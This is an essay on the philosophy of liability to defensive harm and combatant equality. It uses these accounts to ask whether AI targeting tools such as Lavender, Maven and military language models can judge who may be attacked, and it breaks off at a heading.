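# Can AI systems be trusted to judge who is liable to harm?

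## What liability to harm means and where machines are asked to judge it

In moral philosophy, a person is liable to a particular harm if, because of something they have done, inflicting it on them for a particular purpose would not wrong them. If a man attacks a stranger with a knife and the stranger breaks his arm to stop him, most people think the stranger has not wronged him. The attacker was liable to the broken arm. Philosophers use the concept mainly to explain self-defence and killing in war. Until recently, only humans made judgments about liability. Armed forces now use software to find, sort and rank the people and objects they might attack, so part of the judgment, or a substitute for it, has passed to machines.

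Lavender, a tool of the Israeli military, is the best-known case. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it uses machine learning to score residents of Gaza on the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group, and that officers set the score above which they can mark someone as a target. Fortune (2024), relaying the accounts of Israeli intelligence sources, reported that the scores run from one to 100 and that Lavender listed up to 37,000 people at one point. The military disputes this account. In a reply quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

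Lavender's score bears on whether a man belongs to the group, but it leaves open the other questions that decide whether a strike on his home is justified. Even if a man who scores just above the threshold does belong, membership has to be the sort of thing that can remove his protection, whether he fires rockets or keeps the accounts. Killing him must also avert some harm, and there must be no milder option that would avert it about as well. The officer who approves the strike must also consider the people asleep in the next room, whose scores may be close to zero.

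### Liability, desert, consent and the lesser evil

The philosopher Jeff McMahan did much to give "liability" its present meaning. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, borrowed the word from legal theory and gave it a moral sense. In this sense, a person is liable to be killed if they have acted in such a way that killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights, even though they have not consented. This rests on the idea of forfeiture, the loss of a right, or part of one, through one's own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) begins with the example of a jealous man who is trying to kill his rival. The rival can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill the attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that he may throw it. If forfeiture explains this, the attacker has lost the right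 that throwing the grenade would otherwise violate.

Desert differs from liability in that if someone deserves death, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason, because it arises only when someone is going to suffer harm, and it concerns who that should be. McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* describes liability as always instrumental, meaning that harming a liable person prevents harm to someone who is not liable. In 2005 McMahan held that whoever deserves death is also liable to it. In the later chapter he holds that a person can deserve harm without being liable to it, as when someone culpably attempts a murder that is certain to fail, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. On this later view, a file of a man's past crimes is evidence of what he deserves, but it bears on his liability only if those crimes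 are part of why someone now faces harm.

Consent also removes the wrong in harming someone, but the person waives her right rather than forfeiting it, as a kidney donor does when she lets a surgeon cut her open.

Harming people who have neither done nor agreed to anything that would make it acceptable can probably be justified only as a lesser evil, meaning that it prevents something much worse. McMahan stresses that a small gain is not enough, because the moral constraint against harming people is stronger than the constraint against letting them come to equivalent harm. The victims often keep their rights, and others may owe them compensation afterwards. The law can permit killing civilians as an unavoidable side effect of attacking a military target, and McMahan would class this permission as a lesser-evil justification. A strike that kills a fighter and his neighbour may therefore be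 permissible as a whole, but each death needs its own justification, and evidence about the fighter cannot justify killing the neighbour.

### A relation, not a label

Liability to harm is a relation, although in ordinary speech "liable" sounds like a property, as "tall" is. A person is liable to a certain harm, inflicted by certain people for a certain purpose.

Whether someone is liable depends on the harm, its purpose and who inflicts it. A pickpocket may be liable to a hard shove but not to a bullet. McMahan's 2005 article considers whether one might kill a would-be murderer to use his organs for transplants, and finds the suggestion unappealing, though the same man could be liable to killing in self-defence. Kimberly Ferzan argues in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* that an aggressor loses only particular claims against injury, not "the right to life", and only towards people who know that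 they must use defensive force. On this view, a passer-by who shot him out of a private grudge, unaware of the attack, would violate his rights.

Whether a person is liable to harm can also depend on other people's conduct. McMahan imagines two people, A and B, who share responsibility for a situation in which one person must bear the whole of some harm. If A is more responsible than B, only A is liable to it. But if A were less responsible than B, B would be liable instead, even if nothing about B were different.

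This is a problem for any tool that gives each person *p* a score *s(p)* based only on facts about that person. Liability seems to have the form *L(p, h, g, d)*, which is whether *p* is liable to harm *h*, for goal *g*, from defender *d*, in the circumstances of the moment. No threshold on *s(p)* can reproduce *L* in general, because *s(p)* stays the same when the other terms vary. Circumstances matter even in war, where supporters of such tools can fairly reply that the harm (death), the goal (weakening the enemy) and the defender (the army) are already fixed. A ceasefire, a capture team within reach, or the discovery that someone else is much more responsible can each change what it is permissible to do to a man, even if every entry in his file stays the same. A score can therefore be an input to the judgment, perhaps a useful one, but it can't determine liability by itself.

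### The conditions on defensive harm

Most accounts of liability start from an unjust threat, which is a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm and has not consented to it. When the victim of a knife attack draws her own knife, she threatens her attacker, but not unjustly, because he is liable to her defence. He also does not gain a right to defend himself against it. A camera that detects weapons would detect two people with knives. Which of them poses the unjust threat depends on how the fight began, which the image may not show.

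Defensive harm must be necessary even when its target is liable, meaning that no less harmful option would avert the threat acceptably well. McMahan imagines a soldier fighting for an unjust cause who is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 soldiers on the other side. They can stop him with an injury from which he will soon recover, or with one that leaves him in pain for the rest of his life. The lasting injury is unnecessary, since the lesser one would also stop him, but it is not disproportionate, because a painful disability for one attacker is not too great a harm to inflict to save 1,000 lives.

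However, which defence counts as "less harmful" depends on who would be harmed as well as how badly. In another of McMahan's examples, a victim can save herself either by breaking the threatener's arm or by doing something that injures a bystander less severely. She ought to break the arm, although this causes more harm in total, because the threatener has made himself liable to that harm. A program that minimised total harm would injure the bystander instead.

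Proportionality weighs an act's bad effects against its good ones, whereas necessity compares the act with other means to the same end. Narrow proportionality limits the harm done to people who are liable. Killing a thief to save a bicycle violates it, even if nothing short of killing would stop him. Wide proportionality limits the harm done to people who are not liable. Bringing down an occupied block of flats to stop a gunman who threatens one person would violate it. McMahan allows that harm beyond what a person is liable to may still be justified as the lesser evil, but harm that is disproportionate in the wide sense has no further justification.

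Each of these judgments can be fact-relative, depending on how things really are, or evidence-relative, depending on what the available evidence supports. For example, a villain points a gun at you and begins to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty. The evidence supports the judgment that you have to shoot him to survive, even though you are in fact in no danger. McMahan is inclined to think that shooting him would be unjustified but excused, because he finds it odd that a mistake of fact could amount to a justification.

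Machines, like people, have only evidence to go on, and accuracy figures make it easy to confuse liability based on the evidence with liability based on the facts. Fortune's sources said Israeli intelligence knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. To produce that figure, somebody had to decide from evidence who really was a militant, so it measures Lavender against another judgment rather than directly against the facts.

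### What the law of war uses instead

Soldiers cannot investigate the moral responsibility of everyone they might shoot, and the law of war (international humanitarian law) does not require them to. It uses status and conduct in place of liability. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. They may attack a combatant even while he is asleep or cooking dinner, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian loses protection only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch objects to Lavender partly because rating a whole population for suspicion creates presumptions about who is a military target, when the law requires the opposite presumption. The test is harder to apply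 to armed groups that wear no uniform, because membership is uncertain and lawyers dispute how closely a member's role must connect to the fighting before he becomes a lawful target.

Legal targetability and moral liability can each exist without the other. A conscript who defends his country against an aggressor is a lawful target for the invading army, but if liability requires responsibility for an unjust threat, he seems to have done nothing to become liable. McMahan describes an official whose specious legal arguments enabled a government to introduce torture, and argues that this official is liable to proportionate defensive harm. If the same man worked in a wartime ministry and wrote opinions that helped to launch an unjust invasion, he would normally be a civilian whom no one may lawfully attack. The law is also less strict about how much harm may be done. It forbids weapons that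 cause enemy combatants unnecessary suffering but, as McMahan points out, places no proportionality limit on the harm done to them.

A system could therefore answer the legal question very well and the moral one badly. It could also answer both badly, if its designers had it apply a looser criterion than either question requires. Elliott imagines a model that picks out men of fighting age with a connection to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Its output would be weak evidence of whether a given man was a lawful target, and weaker evidence of whether he was liable.

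### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has called for binding new rules on such weapons. According to the ICRC (2026), inputs from the surroundings and a generalised "target profile" trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. Any human judgment about liability must therefore be made before activation, about a type of target rather than the particular person who dies.

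A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a person to approve. Examples include Lavender and Project Maven, a US military programme whose software uses computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an episode from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work; two of them died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The software's detection of the vehicle did not establish whether the men inside were liable to attack.

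General language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest of these systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes their integration into command and intelligence platforms, where they summarise intelligence and generate courses of action. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude within Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. Unlike with a scoring tool, people can also ask a language model directly whether one person may do a particular harm to another, for a particular purpose and given particular alternatives. The model's ability to respond doesn't establish that its answer deserves trust.

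The boundaries between these systems depend partly on how people use them. Elliott relays an allegation, which the Israeli military did not explicitly deny, that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender recommendation before approving it. At that pace, a decision-support system comes close to being an autonomous weapon, because the analyst does little more than press a key to approve.

### The steps of the judgment

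To hand this judgment to a machine, or to check one that already has a part in it, somebody has to settle each of the following:

1. What a person must have done to become liable, and whether blame is required.
2. Whether soldiers on both sides of a war are equally open to attack, or whether the justice of their cause makes a difference.
3. Whether anyone can write the criterion down as rules that a machine could apply.
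4. Whether a machine could learn the judgment from human examples instead, and whose examples those should be.
5. What the available evidence can establish about one particular person.
6. How sure the judge must be before harm is permissible.
7. How much harm is necessary and proportionate, both to the person judged liable and to everyone nearby.

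## The rival accounts of what makes a person liable

A man who attacks a stranger with a knife is about to harm someone unjustly, and he is to blame for it. Either fact might explain why he loses his right not to be harmed in the stranger's defence. But someone can pose an unjust lethal threat by mistake or through bad luck, without being to blame, and philosophers disagree about whether that person is liable to defensive harm.

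### The trouble with simple forfeiture

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976) raised an objection that every account built on forfeiture has to meet: if attacking makes someone lose his right not to be killed, why may his victim not kill him once the threat is over? Suppose Aggressor is driving a tank at Victim, who can save himself only by firing an anti-tank gun. Most people think Victim may fire, and forfeiture seems to explain why. But suppose the tank stalls before Victim fires, and Aggressor climbs out to look at the engine, falls, and breaks both ankles. Victim can now walk away, and surely he may no longer shoot. It doesn't help to reply that shooting would now do no good, because even if Victim were a transplant surgeon who could save five patients with Aggressor's organs, it would still be wrong to kill him.

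A defender of forfeiture could say that Aggressor never lost the right, because the tank was always going to stall and so Victim never needed to shoot. But then forfeiture can't explain why Victim could have fired a minute earlier. The defender could instead say that Aggressor lost the right and regained it once he was harmless. Thomson answers this with another attacker, a man with schizophrenia who believes he is protecting his family from Victim's tank. Victim may shoot him too, yet an innocent man can hardly have forfeited anything. So if Aggressor did forfeit his right, his bad intention must be part of the reason. That intention can outlast the attack, since he may still be plotting on his way to jail. It is hard to see why breaking his ankles would restore a right he lost partly through an intention he still has.

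Thomson also considered redefining the right so that killing Aggressor doesn't violate it, which means he need not lose it. If people have only a right not to be killed unjustly, the explanation is circular, because "killing Aggressor violates no right of his" then means only that killing him is not unjust. The right could instead list its exceptions, but the list would have to cover villains, deluded attackers, babies strapped to tanks and much else, and nobody could write it without first working out when killing is permissible. She found it equally ad hoc to say that Aggressor keeps his right but Victim's more stringent right overrides it, and the lecture ends without a solution.

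In *Killing in War*, as Tadros reports in *Duty and Liability*, McMahan replies that an attacker loses only a limited right, the right not to be attacked for the purpose of averting the threat he is responsible for. Once the tank stalls, there is no threat to avert, and taking Aggressor's organs would serve a different purpose. He never lost his right not to be attacked for that purpose, so it doesn't have to come back. This reply deals with the stalled tank, but to avoid the charge of circularity as well, its defenders have to say what a person must do to lose the limited right, without deriving the answer from the verdicts they want.

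### Six cases

Much of the argument turns on a few imaginary cases, most of which appear in McMahan's 2005 article:

- A man's car breaks down on a stormy night, and he knocks at the nearest house. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison nearby. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife.
- A villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above the deck where you are lying with your leg in traction. He will crush you and survive, unless you impale him on your sun umbrella.
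- A careful driver loses control of his well-maintained car through a freak accident. He will kill a pedestrian unless she blows up the car with him in it.
- A villain ties you to a bomb and secretly rigs a stranger's cell phone to detonate it. The stranger is about to press "send". You can't warn him, but you can shoot him.
- A bomber pilot fighting a just war is about to destroy a military facility near a border. The blast will also kill civilians in the neutral country on the other side, though not disproportionately many. They have an anti-aircraft gun.
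- The villain from the previous section tries to shoot you with a gun that neither of you knows to be empty.

### Thomson's account: he will otherwise violate your right

Fifteen years after the lecture, Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, proposed an account that does without forfeiture. She asks whether the threatening person *has* a right against being killed, however he came to lack it. Her argument has four steps:

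1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. If you do not kill him, he will kill you.
4. Therefore he has no right that you not kill him.

The argument plainly works for a villain who is trying to run you over with a truck. Thomson then supposes that the driver is blameless, because someone has injected him with a drug that has driven him temporarily mad. He still has no right to kill you, and if he has no right to do it, you have a claim against his doing it. The drug gives him a complete excuse, but people need excuses only for what they ought not to do. She concludes that a person can violate a right without being at fault. She goes on to argue that he can do so without acting at all, so that the man falling from the cliff also lacks a right against you. (In her version, you shift an awning and deflect him onto the road. McMahan substituted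 the umbrella to make it a clear case of killing.)

The second step matters because, if it were enough that someone will otherwise kill you, the villain in the truck would be allowed to shoot you in self-defence as soon as you raised your gun. He may not, because he has already lost the right that you would be threatening. For Thomson, the fact that lets you kill him also explains why he may not fight back and why a bystander may help you, which is a large part of the account's appeal.

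McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate anyone's rights, since no moral rule can constrain it, and that the falling man is in the same position because he has no more control over where he lands than the boulder does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Thomson has some room to reply. She can restrict the account to moral agents, and people sometimes fail in a duty without exercising agency, as when someone forgets a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The same entry reports a harder objection from Helen Frowe. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire seems liable to defensive harm. If neither fault nor agency matters, someone who blocks it innocently must be liable too, because he plays the same causal role, yet Thomson denies that you may kill him.

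### The culpability account: blame for an unjust threat

On the culpability account, a person is liable only if he is to blame for an unjust threat. Kimberly Ferzan is its best-known defender. McMahan discusses a broad version that covers people who culpably started a threat but no longer have any part in it. The rationale is that someone who acts culpably could have avoided what he did and should have known to avoid it, so he has little ground for complaint if the harm falls on him.

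Many people think this account makes too few of those who pose threats liable. The careful driver, the mistaken resident and the falling man are all blameless, so none of them is liable. If it is permissible to kill one person to save one other only when the person killed is liable, the pedestrian must let the driver kill her.

The villain with the empty gun raises a different difficulty, because he is fully culpable but poses no threat. Ferzan responds by treating a culpable attempt as sufficient for liability. McMahan tested this idea with a case in which you have secretly emptied a villain's gun. He corners you in an alley and keeps pulling the trigger, while a second villain aims at you from a narrow basement window. You can save yourself only by shooting the first villain so that his body blocks the window. McMahan thought you could do this without wronging him.

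But then it is hard to say where liability ends. It seems to make no difference if the first villain checks his gun and finds it empty before he fires. The same might be said if he made his attempt last month, or against someone else, or if he is an old murderer who was never punished, or merely a harmless but thoroughly nasty man. McMahan found no principled place to draw the line, and he eventually decided that nobody is liable to defensive killing unless they are causally responsible for an unjust threat. He argued from a case of two careful drivers, one of whom loses control and endangers the other. Both took the same risk, but most people would say that only the one who now poses the threat is liable.

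This is a weak basis for judging the villain, because he did something wrong and neither driver did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a case from Lars Christie that supports the opposite view. Five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner of war unjustly. Only one rifle holds real bullets, and none of the men knows which. If the prisoner shoots any of them, the others will run. It is hard to believe that he is justified only if he happens to hit the man with the real bullets. So causation may not be necessary for liability, at least when people are culpable.

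### McMahan's account: responsibility without blame

On McMahan's own account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and the action that created the threat has no objective justification. A person can be responsible in this sense without being blameworthy. The driver is responsible because he freely chose to "set a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk to others. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident by staying at home, but going for a walk did not put anyone at comparable risk. McMahan admits that this difference is slight. He thinks it is decisive because one of them must bear the whole harm, and it is fairer that the person who imposed the risk bears it. If they could divide the harm, the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury rather than kill the driver.

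A justification defeats liability only if it is fact-relative, meaning that it would still hold if the person knew all the relevant facts. On his evidence the driver did nothing wrong by setting out, but nobody who knew that the car would go out of control could justify driving it. The same is true of the resident, whose belief is reasonable but mistaken. The bomber pilot would be justified even if he knew everything, so McMahan holds that he is not liable. The civilians are not liable either, and the bombs will wrong them. McMahan concludes that people may sometimes defend themselves against being wronged, even by a justified act. The civilians may therefore shoot down the pilot, he may kill them first to prevent it, and outsiders must not intervene against either side.

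McMahan thinks that Thomson's account can't support this result. Since the pilot acts with justification, he infringes the civilians' rights without violating them, and on the usual assumption he keeps his own right to life. The civilians would then not be permitted to defend themselves against him. Thomson did not say whether they would be. She discussed a similar bomber but set aside the effect of war on self-defence as too hard.

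The case of an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident is more awkward for McMahan. The driver has a much better reason to be on the road than someone going to the shops, but he has no fact-relative justification for running over a pedestrian. McMahan doubts that the good reason can exempt the driver from liability, because he sees no clear line between driving an ambulance, taking a sick dog to the vet and driving to a philosophy colloquium.

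### Why the harm has to be foreseeable

McMahan once thought that people bear some responsibility for any harm they cause by a voluntary act. He changed his mind because of the case of the cell phone operator. Pressing "send" would be free and voluntary, would directly set off the bomb, and would be unjustified in the fact-relative sense. Yet the operator seems no more responsible than the person falling from the cliff. Unlike the driver, he has no way to foresee harm. But foreseeability alone isn't enough to make someone liable. A murderer's mother could have foreseen a very small chance that her child would grow up to kill, but she is not liable to be killed in defence of his victims, because having a child does not cause the killing in the right sort of way.

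It is unclear how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable. If the standard is demanding, the careful driver is not liable, since the chance that he would kill anyone on that trip was minute. If any possibility counts, the phone operator is liable as well, because someone might have rigged his phone. McMahan says he can't address the problem, and he avoids it with the notion of a "risk-imposing activity", a type of activity that people know, or can see, to carry a risk of significant harm to others, even if the probability is fairly low. Driving is such an activity, but making a phone call is not. On his final condition, a person is responsible for an unjust threat only if his action was of a risk-imposing type, or if he ought to have foreseen a non-negligible risk in the circumstances.

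This moves the problem of probability from the particular act to the type of act, and an act belongs to many types, which can carry different risks. Driving has a non-negligible chance of killing someone, but the chance that safe driving in a well-maintained car will kill a child in a front garden through an unforeseeable mechanical failure is probably negligible. Bazargan (2014) uses this example in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* and suggests that the narrower description omits the other ways safe driving can cause harm, but leaves open how to choose the right description in general.

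Burri (2020) argues in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* that a numerical threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose an activity counts as risk-imposing if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming an innocent person. An experienced owner of a gentle dog could hardly find out whether the risk from her walks exceeds that threshold. There may not even be a fact to find out, because the frequency of serious harm among experienced walkers of gentle dogs in 2018 may differ from the frequency over the previous decade, and neither group is the uniquely correct one for judging her risk.

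Burri proposes a test based on duties of care instead. An activity is risk-imposing if people may engage in it only when they take certain precautions, and they are responsible only for the kinds of harm those precautions guard against. Drivers have to maintain their brakes and watch the road, whereas nobody has to check anything before flipping a light switch. A driver whose engine noise startles a heart patient into a fatal attack is not responsible for the death, since drivers have no duty to guard against such harms. This test separates the driver from the phone operator without using probabilities, but it makes liability depend partly on what people have learned about an activity's dangers. If other people's bad breath turned out to cause lung cancer, talking at close range would not have been risk-imposing before anyone had evidence of the danger.

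Burri does not think that this saves McMahan's account, because she rejects the argument from fairness. Suppose that the driver and the pedestrian both drive equally often and for the same reasons. They have made the same choices, and one of them is behind the wheel of the runaway car only by luck. Or suppose that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, while the pedestrian enjoys cycling and has never needed a car. It then seems less fair that the driver should bear all the harm from a risk that the pedestrian could easily do without. Burri concludes that the argument works only in a society with equal opportunities and avoidable risks, among other conditions that seldom hold. McMahan could answer with his example of two drivers who take the same risk, in which the one who loses control still seems liable. But this answer would also undermine his argument about the pedestrian,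 because choosing to take a risk can't explain a difference in liability between two people who both chose it.

McMahan concedes that the resident comes closest to escaping liability, since he may have had no time to discover his mistake. But unlike the phone operator, the resident knows that he is threatening someone, and McMahan thinks this makes him responsible for ensuring that the threat is not unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which a mother has evidence that the man at the door will murder her child unless she shoots him. Holding her liable for taking a risk that turned out badly seems unfair, because on her evidence morality required her to take it.

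Jonathan Quong holds that the resident is liable and the driver is not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his "moral status" account, the resident is liable because he treats the twin as someone with no right against attack. The driver treats nobody that way, since people have no right that others refrain from careful driving. David Clark objects that this account is too narrow, because a person can also become liable through a mistake about whether anyone is in danger.

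### Bazargan's account: liable, but not to death

Bazargan agrees with McMahan that blameless people can be liable, but he thinks the driver has done too little to be liable to death. On his "complex account", a person who is *n*% responsible for an unjust harm is liable to no more than *n*% of that harm. Someone fully culpable is 100% responsible, and someone whom a tornado throws onto a bystander is 0% responsible. For illustration, minimally responsible threateners such as the driver and the resident are between 5% and 10% responsible. A driver who is 5% responsible for a lethal threat is liable to about as much harm as someone who culpably tries to break someone's wrist. But a careful haulier who is 5% responsible for an explosion that threatens to kill 20 people is liable to death, because 5% of 20 deaths is one death.

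Even so, Bazargan thinks that the pedestrian, or anyone else, may kill the driver as the lesser evil. He uses rough figures to show that an ordinary lesser-evil justification would not permit this. Suppose the driver's liability covers half the harm of death, and a 20-year-old pedestrian has 60 years left to live. The uncovered half amounts to 30 years of life. If harming someone beyond their liability requires a gain ten times as great, killing the driver would have to save 300 years, but it saves only 60. Bazargan therefore gives less weight to the harm that exceeds the driver's liability. His reason is that either death would be unfair, but the pedestrian's would be unfair in a further way, since she would die while someone more responsible escaped.

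On those figures, the 30 years would have to count as six or fewer, a discount of at least 80%. Bazargan's argument supports some discount, but not one that large. His account still has advantages. If the driver keeps part of his right, it makes sense that his family should be compensated, that he may fight back, and that a pedestrian may not kill an unlimited number of careful drivers. Bazargan can also explain why outsiders may not attack the ambulance driver, since everyone has reason to accept some risk in return for having ambulances.

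### Tadros's account: a duty to bear the harm

Tadros doubts that liability has much to do with losing rights. In Britain, when he was writing, people who earned more than £150,000 were liable to pay 50% tax on earnings above that level, though they had not forfeited anything. They had an enforceable duty to pay, and someone with an enforceable duty to bear a burden has no right not to bear it. He concludes that people are liable to whatever harm they have an enforceable duty to bear, though only for the purpose that the duty serves. Responsibility for a threat is one important source of such duties, but not the only one.

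Suppose a child is drowning and you have a duty to save her even if you would lose a finger, but not if you would lose a foot. Tadros argues that if you refuse, someone may throw you into the pond for the child to climb over, even though you will lose a finger. He thinks they may do so even if you are unconscious and have made no choice at all. People can come to have a duty to die in the same way. Five people are running from a tiger that will kill them all unless one stops to fight it. They draw lots fairly, and Bertha is chosen. She must now stop and fight, and if she won't, the others may throw her to the tiger.

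This account handles one kind of case that is a problem for McMahan's. Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, who can survive only by using each of them as a shield against the other's hit man. Neither is responsible for the threat that their own death would avert. Tadros thinks Wayne may use them this way, because each had a duty to stop their own hit man and could have fulfilled it by agreeing to block the other's.

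The main difficulty is that the account replaces one hard moral question with another. To know what someone is liable to, one must first know how much she would have to sacrifice, and Tadros says he is unsure of this even in the pond case; the finger and the foot are stipulations. The account also makes a complete bystander liable to lose a finger. Bazargan treats this as a broader sense of "liability" and sets it aside, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. The disagreement about Wayne is substantive, because it affects whether he may save himself.

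### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether the person is liable to lethal force on each account. "Stated" means that the philosopher who defends the account gives the verdict or, for the culpability account, that McMahan or the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. The other verdicts are inferences from the account's criterion or from similar cases. Tadros's article covers none of the six cases. Its closest case involves an engineer whose remote-controlled plane is about to crash into you because of a quirk of chemistry that nobody could have known about. Tadros holds that the engineer is not liable to death, but that you may deflect the plane even if it will then kill him.

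| | Thomson | Culpability account | McMahan | Bazargan | Tadros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable attacker | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (stated) |
| Mistaken resident | Yes (inferred) | No (stated) | Yes (stated) | No, but killing him is the lesser evil (stated) | To some harm; death unclear (inferred) |
| Falling man | Yes (stated) | No (stated) | No (stated) | No (inferred) | To some harm, not death (inferred) |
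| Careful driver | Yes (inferred) | No (stated) | Yes (stated) | No, but killing him is the lesser evil (stated) | To some harm; death unclear (inferred) |
| Cell phone operator | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (stated) | No (stated) | To some harm, not death (inferred) |
| Bomber pilot | No (inferred) | No (stated) | No, but the civilians may shoot him down (stated) | No, but the civilians may shoot him down (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
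| Villain with an empty gun | No (inferred) | No, unless attempts count (stated) | No (stated) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

All five accounts make the culpable attacker liable, so the designer of a machine that judged only such people could ignore the dispute. The accounts disagree about people who pose a threat without being to blame for it. More information would not settle the disagreement, because each case already stipulates all the facts. A designer who adopts Thomson's criterion decides that others may kill the falling man and the phone operator, whereas the culpability account forbids killing them. Relying on an engineer's sense of what counts as a threat is also a decision about who may be killed.

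The choice of account also determines what the machine would need to find out. On Thomson's account, it would need to know roughly whether a person is about to kill someone who has a right not to be killed by them. On the culpability account, it would need to judge the person's state of mind. On McMahan's, it would need to judge what the person could have foreseen and whether the facts justify their action, and on Bazargan's, how responsible they are as a percentage. A sensor might supply some of the information that Thomson's account requires, but very little of what the others require.

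Even if a system correctly answers that a person is not liable, it may sometimes be permissible to kill him. Bazargan allows anyone to kill the driver. McMahan allows the civilians to shoot down the pilot but forbids outsiders to help them, and it is unclear whether a machine deployed by the civilians would count as an outsider. A system that reports only whether someone is liable would leave out these differences. They could matter a great deal in war, where a conscript who reasonably but wrongly believes that his country is defending itself seems more like the mistaken resident than the villain.

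## Whether soldiers on both sides are equally open to attack

A 19-year-old conscript serves in an army that has invaded a neighbouring country without a just cause. He thinks the neighbour was about to attack, because he has never heard any other account, and he would face the death penalty for deserting. He is asleep in a barracks behind the front while the defending army decides whether to bomb it. Under both combatant equality and the law of war, the defenders may kill him, and he may kill them if he wakes in time. Many philosophers now deny that he may kill the defenders, and some doubt that they may kill him.

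### Walzer's argument for equality

Michael Walzer gave the standard modern defence of combatant equality in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He treats whether a state may go to war as a separate question from how its soldiers may fight, so soldiers can obey every rule of war while serving an unjust cause. Seth Lazar sets out the reasoning in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017). Everyone begins with rights to life and liberty, so soldiers may kill only people who have lost those rights through something they did. Walzer thinks all soldiers have lost them, because they threaten other people and because each, by serving in an army, has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Civilians have done neither, so the same premise explains why soldiers may kill each other and why they may not attack civilians. Anyone who rejects it needs another argument for protecting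 civilians.

Walzer accepts that aggression is a crime, and that a thief who shoots a bank guard can't plead self-defence even if the guard was reaching for his gun. He still thinks an aggressor's soldiers may shoot back, because nobody has to rob a bank, whereas states coerce and persuade men into uniform until personal choice "effectively disappears". He adds that war, unlike robbery, has rules. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, explain that two soldiers could each be open to attack and entitled to fight back because, on Walzer's view, a soldier has only a privilege to kill, which leaves his opponent free to stop him. Walzer's critics reply that people have no right to defend themselves against harm to which they are liable.

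### McMahan's case against it

*The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) begins with surprise attacks. An army that is at home, unmobilised and planning no war threatens nobody, so by Walzer's test its members are still immune from attack. Soldiers who start an unjust war by bombing them therefore act wrongly. A defender of equality between soldiers could say that the victims are dangerous because they would fight if attacked, but so would many civilians. It would also be odd if the aggressors could make their attack permissible by giving the victims enough warning to mobilise.

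McMahan also denies that being dangerous is enough to make anyone liable. A knife attacker gains no right to kill a victim who fights back. McMahan regards a justified war as many people exercising their individual rights of defence together, so he sees no reason why an army that invades unjustly should gain that right either. On his view, invaders who kill the soldiers resisting them are killing innocent people.

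On this view, coercion at most excuses a soldier for fighting in an unjust war. A reasonable belief that his war is just might justify his fighting, if justification depends on evidence. McMahan thinks few soldiers on the unjust side have such a belief. Wars are rarely just on both sides and are sometimes unjust on both, so most soldiers in history have probably fought for an unjust cause. Someone about to kill strangers ought to take that into account.

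Walzer can't rely on the existence of rules either, because rules can limit a wrong without making it permissible. McMahan repeats a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother met bandits on a Chinese river in the 1930s. The bandits' principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to give up, but they were still robbing her.

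Lazar considers the objection about bystanders the simplest and most telling. War almost always kills some bystanders, and soldiers can justify those deaths only by the good that their attack achieves. Soldiers who advance a wrongful aim have no such good to set against the harm. Lazar says, for example, that the capture of Mosul by Daesh (Islamic State) was not worth any innocent deaths. McMahan allows one exception. If soldiers on the just side are about to commit an atrocity, their opponents may use force to prevent it if surrendering would not. But such acts can make up only a small part of an unjust war.

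McMahan replaces Walzer's test with the one he uses for self-defence, which is moral responsibility for an unjust threat. By this test, nearly all soldiers on the unjust side are liable to attack, and very few of their opponents are. Some civilians are liable too. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala, and the new regime returned nationalised land to the company. McMahan thinks the executives were at least as responsible as the soldiers who carried out the coup, and that attacking the executives would have been permissible if it would have prevented the coup as effectively as attacking the soldiers.

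Walzer sometimes finds it hard to treat soldiers on both sides as equals. As Barry and Christie point out, he sympathises with General Eisenhower's refusal to receive a captured German general. Eisenhower blamed the man for taking part in the war rather than for breaking its rules. That blame makes little sense if soldiers are never responsible for the cause they serve.

### The responsibility dilemma

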